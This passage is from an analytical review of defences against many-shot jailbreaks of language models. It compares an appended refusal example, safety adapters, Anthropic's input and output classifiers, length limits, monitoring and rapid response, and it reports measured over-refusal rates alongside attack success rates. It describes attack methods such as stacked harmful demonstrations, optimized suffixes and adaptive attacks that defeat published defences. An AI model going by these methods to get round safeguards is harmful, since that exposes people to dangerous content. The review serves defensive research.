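| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 10.1% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 10.2% | 4.0% |

On Llama, the single refusal did far better than two methods that retrain the model. With those methods, HarmBench success rates were still 28% and 25%. On GPT-4o and Gemini, the attack had little success even without the defence, so the defence could lower the success rate by only about six percentage points. These results can't show how well the defence would protect a strong commercial model on which many-shot attacks usually work.

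The size of the improvement is also uncertain for the open models, because the paper is inconsistent about how many demonstrations were used to measure the undefended rates. If Qwen's rate at 32 demonstrations was 22%, as stated in the text, the defence lowered it by 18.5 points rather than 36. The main conclusion holds either way, because Chen and colleagues report that the defended rates stayed about equally low from 32 to 256 demonstrations.

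With the defence, attack success rates were strikingly similar across four very different models, ranging from 3.5% to 4.5%. Chen and colleagues also tested two multi-turn attacks, and the success rate with the defence was zero in all 16 combinations of model, attack and test set. Without the defence, one of those rates had been 100%. The main results rely on one automatic judge, so an independent replication with human review would be valuable.

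### Why a refusal at the end might work

In Chen and colleagues' account, the harmful demonstrations shift the model's internal activity on the final request *x*, and the refusal shifts it back:

Δ*Z*(*x*) ≈ Δ*Z*_harm(*x*) + Δ*Z*_safe(*x*)

This cannot be right as it stands. Models such as Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so the activity at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A refusal that comes after the request can't change the activity at the request's tokens, so the second term must be zero there. A refusal at the start of the prompt could change that activity, but refusals helped least in that position.

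Applying the account to the last token before the answer partly repairs it. By then, the model has read the demonstrations, the request and the refusal, so all three can affect its activity. But the formula adds the effects of the examples without giving later ones more weight. To explain the gap between 58% and 4.2%, the formula would need to give recent text extra weight. Wei and colleagues' theory has the same problem, since the order of the examples makes no difference in it.

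Researchers could check the repaired account by recording the activity at the last token with the refusal in each of the three positions. If the account is right, only the refusal at the end should move this activity most of the way back towards the harmful region. The experiment in which activity drifted as demonstrations accumulated used undefended prompts, so it doesn't test this.

With the refusal at the end, somebody else's request and its refusal come between the real request and the model's answer. The model might therefore seem safe only because it lost track of the real request. The scores on ordinary tasks suggest that this rarely happened. Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 78.1 to 77.8, and its scores on two tests with long documents fell by less than half a point.

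### Costs of the added refusal

The extra example added about 0.05 seconds to Llama's response time on a prompt with 64 demonstrations. A filter that needs a second pass over the prompt added 0.9 seconds, and a method that generates and ranks five answers added 7.5 seconds.

Over-refusal rose only slightly on the two sets of harmless questions that Chen and colleagues used, XSTest and OKTest. Llama's rate of unnecessary refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on XSTest and from 8.0% to 8.4% on OKTest. Qwen's rose from 19.3% to 19.7% on XSTest and from 1.6% to 3.2% on OKTest. By contrast, one of the retraining methods raised Llama's rate on XSTest from 9% to 28%. Chen and colleagues report no over-refusal rates for GPT-4o or Gemini.

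None of these tests covers prompts with dozens of legitimate examples, the ordinary use that the defence seems most likely to disrupt. A company might show a model a hundred abusive messages with the correct label for each, then ask it to label another. The refusal inserted at the end of a prompt is meant to stop the model from following an attacker's examples, but it could also stop the model from following the company's.

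Chen and colleagues also did not test attacks designed to defeat this defence. Some of the attacks they used adapt to the model's replies during a conversation, but they were not built with knowledge of the added refusal. Chen and colleagues list tests against more adaptive adversaries as future work. For now, the 4% figures describe how the defence performs against attackers who don't know about it.

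### Small additions that act on every token

Keeping the defence out of the prompt is one way to avoid the problem of position. Lowet and Kurzeja trained adapters, small sets of extra numbers that a developer can add to a model's weights and later remove. They also trained a version that changes the model's internal activity directly. Both act on every token, so filler text can't move them further from the request.

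The training data contained no jailbreaks or harmful requests. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 stories and advice conversations in which an AI system followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. It wrote a similar number based on a handbook about careful work, with no ethical content. The researchers trained one adapter on each set and subtracted the second adapter from the first to remove the effects of style and format.

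The resulting adapters remained effective at every prompt length tested. Against two attacks that escalate over several turns, they raised the share of attacks the model resisted by around 30 percentage points. The side effects were much larger than those of Chen and colleagues' single refusal. The share of harmless requests that the model refused rose by 10 to 18 points, and the model became somewhat worse at coding and tool use.

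A provider can change an adapter's strength while the model is running, so it could accept more over-refusal only in conversations that already look suspicious. But the main results come from a 4-billion-parameter model, and the effects on three other small models were generally weaker and more variable. The experiments did not include many-shot attacks.

### Classifiers on the way in and out

Defences that add text or adapters still rely on the model to refuse. A separate classifier can block a prompt or an answer even when the model would comply. Many-shot attacks seem easy for an input classifier to detect, because the prompt contains dozens of openly harmful answers. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) found that plain many-shot prompts had a success rate of zero against models protected by Llama Guard 2, an open classifier from Meta. This result doesn't cover attackers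 who adapt their prompts to the classifier.

An output classifier checks the model's answer rather than the prompt. Anthropic researchers describe a system with both input and output classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). They listed permitted and forbidden types of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and fine-tuned the classifiers on those examples. After every token of an answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

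This output classifier receives only the answer, not the demonstrations that weakened the model's refusals. Sharma and colleagues say it mitigates many-shot jailbreaking, but the published evidence for this is indirect. The researchers offered rewards of up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An estimated 183 people together spent more than 3,000 hours on serious attempts. Many-shot jailbreaking was not among the most successful attacks, but the researchers give no separate success rate for it.

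None of the 113 entries answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. However, the classifiers in this contest were far too strict for everyday use, because they would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. In 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and cut the success rate of an automated set of attacks from 86% to less than 5%. The paper's abstract reports the 0.38 points together with the contestants' 3,000 hours, but the contestants never attacked this version. When the researchers applied the improved method to the full range of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

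### A cheaper system for everyday use

A year later, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a design that needs much less compute. Its first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that takes as input the protected model's internal activity as it generates text. The model has already computed this activity, so the probe adds almost no compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. The final score is a weighted average of the two stages' scores.

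The table compares this system with three earlier ones. A vulnerability counts as high-risk if a single attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
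| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

If the previous generation added roughly a quarter to the compute needed to run a model, as the 2025 version did, the new system adds less than 1%.

The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, comes from a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the classifier ran in the background without blocking anyone. Some of those requests may have been real attempts to get dangerous information, so the share of false alarms could be lower. Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, but their own version of the previous generation had already reached 0.073%. Two of the systems in the table had lower refusal rates than the final one.

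The gain in robustness is less certain than the saving. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding one or none would happen by chance about 12% of the time, even if the attempts were independent. The trials also differed in their questions and rewards. In 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the production system to answer all eight questions with even half the usual detail. Experts outside the reward programme did find such general attacks on the two-stage system without the probe, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

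These classifiers detect only content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are not meant to stop a many-shot attack that asks for insults or help with fraud. A classifier with a wider scope would have to make harder distinctions, and its false-alarm rate could be much higher than 0.05%. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages for its highest-risk subjects. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns a subject such as biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines only the conversations that the first one flags.

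### Limits on prompt length

A provider could stop attacks that use hundreds of demonstrations by limiting prompt length. Anthropic rejects this as a general solution because it would make models less useful.

The results for Claude 2.0 suggest that a limit on prompt length would have to be strict to stop the attack. The attack almost never worked with eight demonstrations, but with 16 it began to work on questions about deception. A limit of around 2,700 tokens would have been needed to keep attackers to eight demonstrations of the average length in Anthropic's longest prompts. That is far too short for a long report or a large piece of software.

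Even that limit would probably have allowed few-shot attacks such as the ten demonstrations that often worked on GPT-4 in Wei and colleagues' study. A length limit can therefore restrict the largest attacks, but stopping smaller ones requires a model or filter that resists the first few demonstrations.

### Monitoring accounts and responding to new attacks

Monitoring limits the number of attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the provider closes the account after ten attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding stays below 10%. This assumes that the provider notices the failed attempts and that the attacker can't open another account. Monitoring also does little against someone who already has a reliable attack. None of the studies discussed here measured how much closing accounts reduces misuse.

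A provider can also use the attacks it observes to update its defences. Peng and colleagues simulated this with six kinds of jailbreak and three models. They had a language model write many variations on one successful example of each kind, then fine-tuned the input classifier on them. This reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and of unseen modified versions by a factor of more than 15.

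Without the variations, the average attack success rate after fine-tuning was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with up to 1,000 variations on each kind of attack. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly, perhaps partly because the researchers fine-tuned the classifier on harmless conversations from the same collection they used to measure those refusals.

In this simulation, the defender had already identified the successful attacks. A real provider has to find them among ordinary traffic and update its system before many people use them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a quick response isn't enough if one answer could cause serious harm. A quick response is better suited to misuse that needs a long series of answers, or to attackers who first try a new jailbreak on something minor, which gives the provider time to react.

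### Tests by attackers who know the defence

Most of the low attack success rates against added-text defences come from tests using fixed attacks that predate the defence. These tests favour the defender, who can adjust the defence until the known attacks fail, while the attacker cannot adapt in response.

The attack success rates reported for a defence can be misleadingly low. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and put considerable resources into them, the success rate exceeded 90% for most of the 12.

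Wei and colleagues found a smaller example when they tested their two refusals against an attack that adds optimized text to a request. When they optimized the text on other models, without the defence, the refusals cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 60% to 4%. When they optimized it on Vicuna itself with the refusals in place, the defence cut the rate only from 95% to 75%. The second attack also had access to the model's internal calculations, so knowledge of the defence may not explain the whole difference. Still, a reader who saw only the first result would greatly overestimate the protection.

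By this standard, the evidence for Anthropic's classifiers is stronger than the evidence for Chen and colleagues' added refusal. In the 2025 contest, Sharma and colleagues told participants how the system worked, let them see which of their answers had succeeded, and paid them for progress. But Anthropic both designed and judged the contest, and a determined adversary might have more time or skill than the participants.

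Nasr and colleagues tested whether attackers could break each defence, not how difficult it would be. They assume an adversary with plenty of computing power, as is usual in security research. A defence can fail such a test and still be useful if breaking it takes long enough for the provider to notice. The one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production system took 30 hours to find, but once someone has found an attack, others may be able to use it in minutes.
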